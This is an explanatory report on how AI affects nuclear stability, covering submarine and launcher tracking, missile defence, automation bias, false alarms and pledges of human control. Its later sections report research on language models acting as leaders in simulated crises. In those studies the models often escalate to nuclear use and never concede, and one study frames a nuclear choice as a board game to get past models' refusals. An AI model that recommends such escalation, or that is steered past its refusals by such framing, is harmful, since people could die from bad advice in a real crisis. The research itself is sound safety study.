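Perry World House thinks the obstacles to agreements on AI are real but overstated: the technology changes quickly, governments want to keep their options open while it is new, and private companies do much of the work. Armed forces take years to adopt new tools, so an agreement signed today would not be out of date within months. Companies have also published many of their standards and testing methods, which negotiators can refer to without exposing military secrets. Perry World House sees more hope for agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons, if they also suit China, than for most other nuclear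 or AI agreements.

A limit on training advanced AI models would be much easier to verify than the separate agreements needed for military drones and hacking tools, which pose the most immediate dangers. Inspectors could probably notice a huge new project to train a more advanced model. They would have much more trouble proving that a drone could not choose its own targets, because its owner could install different software after they left. A finished model is also easy to copy and hide.

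## Can AI find and destroy hidden nuclear forces?

Nuclear powers hide many of their weapons because missile silos no longer protect them well. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017 better guidance had raised this to about 90%, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. One warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. AI had little to do with this change, but the change left concealment as the main protection. AI could weaken that protection because it is good at finding faint patterns in large amounts of data.

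Missile submarines spend long periods submerged, and mobile launchers carry missiles by road or rail, so an attacker who knows where either was yesterday still can't hit it today. The United States keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains that American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines stay in seas close to home, where ships, aircraft and air defences can protect them, because they are easier to detect and their ports are near American allies.

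### Five submarines

Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the five attempts are independent, the chance that no submarine survives is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the attacker's chance against each submarine rises to 90%, the chance that none survives rises to 59%. There is still a 41% chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can destroy many cities.

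| Chance of destroying each submarine | None of 5 survives | None of 10 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, independently | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90%, independently | 59% | 35% |
| 99%, independently | 95% | 90% |
| 99% if a new technique works, 0% if it fails, with even odds that it works | 48% | 45% |

The chance of losing all five submarines depends heavily on whether the risks to each are independent. Each submarine is about as safe in the last row as in the first, but the chance of losing all five is 48% instead of 3% because one discovery exposes them all, so building more submarines hardly helps. But if all the submarines depend on the same secret, one countermeasure can also protect them all. In the second row, a 50% chance that the defender has a countermeasure that completely defeats the attacker's technique would reduce the chance of losing all five from 59% to 30%.

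Countries have a good reason to keep some weapons at sea and others on land, since a breakthrough in finding submarines might be useless against truck-mounted missiles. Small forces are more exposed. If a country has only one submarine at sea, an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying it has the same chance of destroying the whole sea-based force.

### The case that hiding is getting harder

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. By 2017 the United States had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and could send what they detected to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press included AI among several advances that added to the effect of better sensors and more accurate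 weapons.

They also pointed out that, at times during the Cold War, the United States tracked every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Submarines can therefore be tracked without AI. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, and no American president attempted a disarming strike.

Bracken, a Yale professor, makes a stronger claim for AI in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026). He argues that AI can combine data from satellites, drones, hacked phones and other sources to track targets that were once safe because they moved, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to the phone apps that car insurers use to learn how their customers drive, which can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. The comparison works better for launchers on land, whose crews may carry phones and use roads, than for submarines. Insurers' customers also install the app voluntarily,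 in return for a discount, while missile crews try not to be found.

Forecasts of a "transparent ocean", in which submarines can no longer hide, vary widely. An Asia Times article suggested it might arrive by the 2030s. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *Will Science and Technology Make the Oceans Transparent?* (2020) judged it likely by the 2050s, using a model that its creators called inherently subjective. The German broadcaster DW reports that Chinese developers of a submarine-hunting AI hope to connect it to drone swarms, ships and underwater robots. This network is not yet a working system.

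### Launchers on land

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three RAND workshops held in 2017, where nuclear and AI specialists discussed the period up to 2040. One group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that AI could let a state track and target its rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent AI researcher, disagreed because people can fool most machine-learning systems with misleading data. If the second group is right, a state that fears being tracked can use decoys and other deception without having to match its rival's satellites.

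An attacker who has found a launcher still has to hit it before it drives away. RAND's earlier modelling suggested that this would take three to five nuclear warheads per launcher if they were fired from submarines with a flight time of ten minutes. Destroying 100 launchers could therefore take 300 to 500 warheads. If the missiles were fired from much closer, one or two warheads per launcher could be enough, and at very short range even conventional weapons might work.

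An attacker would therefore need to station forces near the launchers, where the other side would probably notice them, and would have only minutes to strike. Geist and Lohn saw some hope in this, because two countries could agree not to base such weapons within a certain distance of each other's launchers, and inspectors could check the agreement without examining anyone's software.

In the late 1980s an American research project tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for attacking Soviet mobile missiles, but the AI of the time wasn't good enough. Today's AI is far better at analysing images, but it cannot shorten a missile's flight or provide pictures of a place that no sensor is watching.

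### Submarines at sea

The most recent technical studies cast much more doubt on the transparent ocean. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies most often expected to expose submarines and found that only one use of AI would improve detection: helping to analyse recordings from passive sonar, which listens for submarines without emitting sound. Sanchez expects the gains to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. In an earlier talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez said that quantum sensors would not solve the problems that limit detection today, and that satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances.

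Sanchez had to rely on unclassified research, and navies keep their best results secret. The conclusion also applies only to submarines that can survive now. A noisy submarine that a rival can already follow sometimes may become easier to follow, even if the quietest ones stay hidden.

Stefanick also expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years. Despite better sonar and software, the distance at which one submarine can hear another seems to be shrinking, and nuclear submarines have occasionally collided because neither crew detected the other. Software cannot fully make up for a quieter target in a noisy ocean, because a system sensitive enough to pick up faint signals also produces more false alarms.

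False alarms can far outnumber real detections, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a navy divides 30 million square kilometres of ocean into 300,000 squares and looks for five submarines. It detects each submarine 90% of the time and gets a false alarm from one in every 1,000 empty squares. Each search then produces about 300 false alarms and four or five real detections, so each alarm has only a 1.5% chance of being a submarine. If AI eliminated nine-tenths of the false alarms, that chance would rise to 13%, but ships or aircraft would still have to investigate about 35 alarms spread across an ocean before the submarines moved on.

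Ocean warming may be making submarines harder to detect. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming is changing how sound travels underwater, which is reducing detection range in most of the areas studied. Covering more of the ocean with sensors is also difficult. A witness told a UK Parliament committee that NASA had once used several layers of sensors to see everything from the surface to the seabed, but only in a small area of coastal water.

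New technology also helps countries protect their missile submarines. Stefanick argues that Russia and China can install sensors and underwater drones near their own coasts more easily than the United States can maintain them thousands of kilometres from home. The main threat to Russian and Chinese missile submarines has long been American attack submarines, whose number fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. In a war, the attack submarines would also have to sink ships, strike targets on land and protect supplies.

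Cheaper hardware could weaken some of these objections. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI might cut the cost of developing and making military equipment by 90%. A country with a large lead in AI could then build the forces for a disarming strike faster than its rival could build defences. This wouldn't require a breakthrough in detection, since a navy with ten times as many ships and drones can investigate ten times as many alarms. But the lead would have to last long enough for factories to produce the equipment, and the rival would have to be unable to buy or copy the same methods cheaply. If both sides' costs fall, decoys and underwater guards also become cheaper.

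Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who study technology and national security, told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that AI could plausibly improve targeting, but that physics and countermeasures severely limit how much it would help an attacker. This seems the best reading of the public evidence. AI probably makes some launchers and noisier submarines easier to find, but nobody has shown that it can find a whole modern force at once.

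### Missile defence after a first strike

A first strike doesn't have to destroy every weapon if the attacker can shoot down the missiles that survive. The effect of missile defence therefore depends heavily on who strikes first. The table shows an invented country with 400 warheads, facing a defence that can engage 50 incoming warheads, with an 80% chance of stopping each.

| Share destroyed in a first strike | Warheads left to retaliate | Expected number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
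|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 360 | 0% |
| 90% | 40 | 8 | About 1 in 7,500 |
| 98% | 8 | 1.6 | 17% |

A missile defence that is almost useless against a full arsenal can still stop most of the missiles left after a successful first strike, so it can create a security dilemma. Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence, creates this dilemma because it is meant to stop missiles from major powers as well as from smaller states such as North Korea.

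Decoys can defeat much of this imaginary defence. If the 40 surviving warheads travel with 160 identical-looking decoys, the defence will engage only about ten real warheads, and about 32 will get through instead of eight. AI would help if it could tell the warheads from the decoys. Fearon, who expects deterrence to survive advanced AI, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that attackers have too many ways to make this harder, such as using missiles that change course unpredictably. A country could also deliver a bomb without a missile, by smuggling it or sending it into a port on an underwater drone.

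*Superintelligence Strategy*, by contrast, warns that advanced AI might produce both a transparent ocean and a missile defence that prevents retaliation. AI short of general intelligence is much further from doing either. But improvements in tracking and defence multiply each other's effect, so a state may worry about the two together even if neither alone would threaten it.

### What frightened states do

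Geist and Lohn's most important point was that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A state cannot safely test whether its rival could destroy its weapons, and it has good reason to assume the rival could. Geist and Lohn also thought a system that almost worked might be even more dangerous than one that worked well. Their workshop participants expected the riskiest period to come just after a new capability appeared, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely.

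Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers and thinks its rival could destroy half of them, leaving ten. If it comes to believe that AI would let the rival destroy 90%, it would need 100 launchers to have about ten left. A mistaken belief about AI could therefore persuade a government to expand its force to five times its size. The rival would see the new launchers but not the reason for them, and might take them as evidence of aggression.

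Dispersing existing weapons costs less than building new ones. A government can send more submarines to sea or move launchers out of their garages, but in a crisis this can look like preparation for war. A government can also adopt launch on warning, which protects its missiles from a disarming strike but makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

Russia has already made some of these choices. Around 2000 it expected to rely on mobile missiles and scrap the large silo-based ones it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Instead it developed the Sarmat, a large new silo-based missile that would probably not survive a first strike, which gives leaders a strong reason to fire it early. Geist and Lohn thought Russia changed its plan partly because it feared its mobile missiles were vulnerable. They attributed this fear to a combination of American capabilities, of which AI was only one.

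Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a state worried about its ability to retaliate is more likely to accept risky automation in its nuclear forces. Fear of AI that can find hidden weapons could thus lead a state to adopt a more dangerous use of AI in its own forces. The danger may be greatest for countries with small arsenals. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes the argument that such a country has reason to "go early and go massively" in a crisis, before it loses its weapons.

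Optimists answer that even a vulnerable arsenal deters. They think a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to put off an attacker, according to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter published by NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute. Few leaders would accept even a 5% chance of losing their largest cities. Like Fearon's case for deterrence, this argument is weaker in a crisis, when a leader who expects an attack anyway may hope to reduce the damage by striking first.

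Lieber and Press doubted that governments could avoid much of the danger by not pursuing disarming capabilities. They considered an arms race nearly inevitable because the good sensors and accurate weapons that the United States needs for conventional war also threaten nuclear forces. They recommended that the United States improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear weapons and avoid cutting its own arsenal, since a smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets to destroy. They admitted that these improvements might provoke rivals to build more weapons or deploy them more dangerously. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) replied that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American submarines were becoming vulnerable. If they are right, the case for keeping a large American arsenal is weaker, though the fears of countries with noisier submarines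 may still be justified.

### China's growing arsenal

China has been expanding its nuclear forces, which fits this argument. The US Defense Department estimated that China had a stockpile in the low 200s of warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by mid-2024. Geist and Lohn reported in 2018 that China seemed to believe the United States was trying to use AI to threaten its nuclear forces, and that this possibility seriously alarmed Chinese planners because they relied heavily on mobile missiles. They noted that American technology for tracking a smaller power's launchers might eventually work against China's.

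However, the timing suggests that recent AI was not the main cause. In 2021 analysts using satellite images found about 300 missile silos under construction in China, so the decision to build them came before the general-purpose AI agents of 2026 and probably before today's language models. Silos are also a strange response to better tracking, because they are easy to find and cannot move. They make more sense as a way to give an attacker too many targets (aiming two warheads at each of 300 silos would take 600 warheads) or as part of a plan to launch on warning.

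China had many other reasons to want more weapons. American missiles had become more accurate, and American missile defences had improved. A war over Taiwan had become easier to imagine, and China may have wanted an arsenal that matched its status as a great power. In one scenario at the 2017 RAND workshops, China slowly caught up with America and Russia in nuclear weapons. The organisers treated this as part of the setting in which AI might develop, not as an effect of AI.

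China's motives for expanding its submarine fleet are similarly mixed. Horowitz (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China is adding advanced submarines partly to complicate American military planning in an area where America and its allies have long had the advantage. These submarines would be useful in a conventional war even if AI posed no threat to China's nuclear weapons.

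AI could still keep the build-up going after its original causes have faded. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) describes a nuclear order that is more volatile because it now has three main powers instead of two. If China adds missiles because it fears American tracking, the United States may add warheads to cover the new targets, and Russia, which had nothing to do with China's original fear, may then respond to the American increase.

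## Does AI in weapons, warning and command make escalation more likely?

A state whose nuclear weapons are well hidden can still end up in a war it does not want because of a false alarm, a mistaken strike or bad advice. AI could make each of these more or less likely. Armed forces already use it heavily to find targets in battle, and they are developing it for systems that detect missile attacks. Governments have revealed very little about whether they use AI to advise leaders on nuclear weapons, so the evidence on that use comes mostly from experiments.

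### Weapons and targeting aids

In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and uses AI to identify possible targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that it gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Before the war, 20 people using Maven had performed about as well as a targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Israel has used systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza, and Ukraine uses several programs that combine battlefield data and make recommendations.

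People using these aids still decide whether to attack. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone switches it on. Some air-defence systems have been able to do this for decades, because an incoming missile may leave no time for a person to decide.

Targeting aids can make a war more dangerous even if they are as accurate as people, because they let a military attack more targets faster. If 1% of identifications are wrong, a campaign against 100 targets will include about one mistake, and a campaign against 5,000 will include about 50. Any of the misidentified targets could be a radar or command post that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces, and the enemy might mistake its loss for the start of a disarming strike. Faster attacks also leave the enemy less time to work out what is happening.

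AI can also pass on mistakes in the intelligence it receives. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab on 28 February, which killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. American forces used AI to identify targets in the same war, but that alone does not establish that AI selected the school.

Older accidents show that people can trust automated systems too much or too little. In 2003, failures in the software that Patriot missile batteries used to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) notes that crews had also got used to leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's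 correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

Weapons without crews can also make a crisis easier to end. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people and was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have found it harder to hold back if a pilot had died.

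### Flash wars

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. American regulators concluded that a large automated sale of futures contracts helped set off this "flash crash". High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which pushed prices down further. Paul Scharre, who writes about military technology, and others fear that autonomous weapons could set off a "flash war" in the same way, with each side's software responding to the other's before anyone can intervene.

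Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drones, and each side's software responds to a hostile act with one that is 20% stronger. The tenth response is about six times as strong as the original act. Leaders would have ten days to stop the fighting before it reached that level if people took a day to approve each response, but only one minute if the software responded every six seconds without approval.

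Whether the fighting grows depends on the product of the two sides' response rates. If one side answers each attack with 120% of its force and the other answers with 80%, each full exchange leaves the violence at 96% of its previous level, and the fighting dies down. One cautious side can therefore prevent a spiral if its caution outweighs the other's aggression. Neither side can be sure of this beforehand, because rivals do not let each other test their software.

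In some ways a flash war would be worse than a flash crash. In the 2010 crash, an automatic five-second pause in trading helped stop the fall, and the exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades. Rival navies have no shared authority that can pause a battle, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship.

But the comparison also exaggerates the danger. Trading programs trade with one another all day and can move billions of dollars in seconds, whereas drones have to travel to their targets and soon run out of ammunition. Commanders can also limit where a drone may go and how many shots it may fire before a person has to approve more. No state is known to let software launch nuclear weapons by itself. A flash war would therefore be more likely to leave leaders with a damaged fleet and conflicting accounts of who fired first than to start a nuclear exchange directly. Their response would depend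 on what they believed and how long they had to decide.

### False alarms

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a nuclear attack on a given day. A warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without an attack. Over a million days, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms. Therefore, only 99 of the roughly 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, would signal a real attack.

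In general, if *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* is the chance of detecting a real attack and *f* is the false-alarm rate:

chance that an alarm means an attack = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The table shows what happens if AI removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, and if the alarm comes during a severe crisis.

| Situation | Chance of attack before the alarm | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm means an attack |
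|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |
| Peacetime, with AI | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 50% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |
| Severe crisis, with AI | 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 99% |

The same alarm that an officer should probably dismiss in peacetime is probably real in a crisis, if the officer has judged the danger correctly. Leaders who overestimate their rival's hostility will therefore find false alarms more convincing.

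In this example, AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, but each one that remains is harder to dismiss. If officers became more than ten times as likely to act on each false alarm, accidental war would become more likely even though the warning system had improved.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations between the superpowers were very bad. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, dismissed the warning. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites' sensors had probably registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors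 might also have doubted the warning, but he spared them having to decide in a few minutes.

The missing radar confirmation was valuable evidence. Suppose a second, equally reliable warning system is added to the example and gives no alarm. Without AI, the chance of an attack falls from 9% to about 0.1% in peacetime, and from 91% to about 9% in the crisis. The second system helps this much only if the two can fail separately. A program that merges satellite and radar data into a single score could hide a disagreement between them. If it takes both readings from the same faulty source, an officer may mistake one confirmation for two.

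A modern AI system might have recognised the sunlight, especially if its training had included similar cases. It would have had more trouble reasoning, as Petrov did, that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, because that depends on knowing what an attacker would want. Agahi likewise thinks AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context to judge whether they are a threat.

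The Soviet Dead Hand was a system for retaliating after an attack that cut off the country's leaders, who could activate it during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, the officers in its bunker could send up rockets that would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. The system could make a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who trusted it could wait for proof of an attack instead of firing on a warning. But it also left a few officers, unable to reach anyone above them, to decide whether the sensors were right.

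### What AI is doing in nuclear forces

Agahi writes that AI could improve early warning by comparing the heat from a suspected launch with records of known missiles, or by detecting that strange readings come from a broken sensor. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to rule out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other data to find connections that analysts miss. These plans and projects are not evidence that false alarms have become rarer.

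In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which operates America's nuclear forces, said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander was talking about analysing large amounts of data, which could mean anything from sorting maintenance records to interpreting a possible attack.

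Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that using AI in the nuclear chain of command offered opportunities as well as risks. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), they found that the Pentagon was giving this use a low priority and concentrating instead on planning, intelligence, operations and office work. They write that it still uses AI to protect nuclear command networks from hackers. This is one of the safer uses, since a program that looks for intruders does not have to determine whether a nuclear attack is under way.

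The low priority delays both the benefits and the risks, but AI outside the nuclear forces could still affect a nuclear crisis. A president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons would rely on reports about the conventional war, and AI already helps to produce such reports.

### Do people trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. To measure it, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge each picture. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

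People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving its advice. The chance rose to 25% for people who knew a little more, and fell to 16% for those who knew most. People seem to become overconfident in AI when they know a little about it, then learn its limits as they find out more. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, since participants got only about 53% of the practice questions right, hardly better than guessing. Many therefore had good reason to listen to advice from a source that claimed to know more.

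Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and changed their answers much less often. The rates of changed answers are 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in the paper's summary tables, but 6.5% and 11.6% in its main discussion. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this information made almost no difference to civilians.

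Military training may explain the result, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice questions right, against 52% for the civilians, and people who can identify aircraft themselves need less advice. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. Neither group had to decide within minutes whether a country was under nuclear attack.

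Better technology could make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators of a warning system that has been right for ten years get little practice at doubting it. Armed forces could deal with this by secretly inserting false alarms into exercises and recording how many the operators catch.

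### Language models in simulated crises

To study how AI might advise leaders, researchers have had language models play the leaders in simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models. In each simulation, one model ran eight imaginary countries, which interacted for 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade negotiations to a nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and to build up their countries' armed forces.

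Nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2% of actions by the four models that developers had trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, and about 7% of those by GPT-4-Base, which had no such training. One of GPT-4-Base's nuclear attacks came with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept, and much more capable systems have since replaced all five models.

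In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a choice with a more extreme one and told only the side that had made the choice.

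In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached different levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

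The last column includes all-out wars caused by the game's accident rule as well as those a model chose. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it twice chose a less extreme nuclear option that the game turned into all-out war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made an opponent back down, and were followed by de-escalation only a quarter of the time.

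GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only some of Payne's scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, a model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure may be less restrained in a crisis.

The game's rules also encouraged escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side that gained enough won, even if it had used nuclear weapons. A real leader could not count that as a victory if the other side's remaining missiles were about to destroy the capital.

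In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose from fixed lists of options in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but chose to threaten nuclear use in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

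These results look far less alarming than Payne's, partly because they measure how often single answers escalate, while Payne's measure how often whole games do. Each of Payne's games contained about 30 choices. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 45% of games would include at least one. The rules and each side's reactions to the other probably explain much of the remaining difference. Officials who consulted a model throughout a long crisis would also ask it many questions, so a low rate per answer is only partly reassuring.

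The models were also inconsistent. When a model answered the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases it chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

### How models compare with people

The models' choices are hard to interpret without knowing what people would have done. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison. In the study, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a fictional confrontation between America and China near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models simulated teams facing the same situation. Players could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear.

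GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were sometimes more aggressive, for instance in using a new AI weapon, but also more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon. The simulated discussions had far too little disagreement. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the players' choices, so the model was a poor substitute for a real group of people who disagree.

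Nobody has published a comparable test of the 2026 models against experts in a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and Payne relied on history, which has no case of nuclear use in a crisis between great powers. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that held leaders back in 1962, or may have learned from Cold War writing that treated small nuclear weapons as usable. Some officials still think this way. Perry World House quotes Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, as saying in August 2026 that the United States would focus on limited nuclear options that could help it manage escalation.

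### Does simulated play predict real advice?

A model's behaviour in a game may be weak evidence of the advice it would give on a real decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) presented a nuclear decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked about it directly. Only one of the two countries in the game had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory.

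Five of the nine models launched in at least two-thirds of runs, whatever the language and situation. Other models' launch rates varied a great deal. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese resulted in a rate of 37%. If one sentence about language can make this much difference, it is hard to predict what a model would recommend to a real government that gave it different instructions and secret documents.

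Rivera and colleagues reply that armed forces would also give their models goals and historical background, so simulations can reveal some of the risks. This is a good reason to use simulations to find possible failures, but not to estimate how often those failures would happen.

The experiments also test an unlikely use of language models. Payne says no one proposes letting them make nuclear decisions. An official is more likely to ask a model to summarise intelligence, predict a rival's response or list options. A summary that leaves out a rival's offer to talk could do more harm than an openly reckless recommendation, which the official would probably reject. A better experiment would give experienced officers the same crisis with and without a model's help, and compare their decisions.

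### Wars provoked by a third party

In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened to attack Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and the dispute went no further. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) uses this incident to revive the Cold War idea of a catalytic war, in which a third party provokes two nuclear powers into fighting each other. People feared then that a small nuclear state might do this to the United States and the Soviet Union, but it never happened.

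Johnson thinks AI and other new technologies make it easier to try to provoke escalation. A terrorist group that could never obtain a nuclear weapon might be able to spread convincing false information during a crisis. In theory it could also break into an early-warning system, though this would be much harder.

A false story can be dangerous without persuading anyone to launch missiles, because it can make a false alarm more believable. In the earlier example, a faked video of missile launchers leaving their base might raise a government's estimate of the chance of attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. An ordinary false alarm that day would then seem 91% likely to be real instead of 9%, even though nobody had tampered with the warning system.

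The deception would have to survive checks by intelligence agencies and denials from the other side, and the false alarm would have to come at the right time. Pakistan and Israel were not already in a military confrontation in 2016, and the mistake led only to a tweet. Most states would also be reluctant to start a nuclear war whose fallout and economic effects could reach them. The risk is greatest when two nuclear powers are already fighting and have stopped talking, because a direct call between their leaders is one of the quickest ways to expose a fake.

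### Pledges of human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp, who had called for such a commitment from China, describe the agreement as a valuable first step. Jensen and colleagues say seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some form of this promise. Schwartz and Horowitz do not count Russia, perhaps because they require a clearer statement. Perry World House says governments have readily rejected the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons but have not made formal commitments.

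Even if every state kept a promise to leave nuclear launch decisions to humans, most of the dangers would remain, because the promise would not cover AI that selects conventional targets, interprets warnings or prepares the president's options. A president could keep the promise and still approve a launch after reading a mistaken AI summary for two minutes. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, asks what human control means if leaders depend on AI assessments or have too little time to question them.

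The pledges are also hard to verify, since no government will let a rival inspect its nuclear command software. But a public promise can still give officers and officials a reason to object if someone proposes an automatic launch system, and give diplomats a basis for further negotiation. A more ambitious agreement could require governments to show leaders the original sensor data as well as an AI's conclusion, or to wait for confirmation from a separate system.

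Training is another partial remedy. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on the military use of AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are encouraging, but they come from cadets identifying aircraft, which is very different from senior officers judging a nuclear warning. Presidents and prime ministers may get no such training.

### Fail-safe reviews

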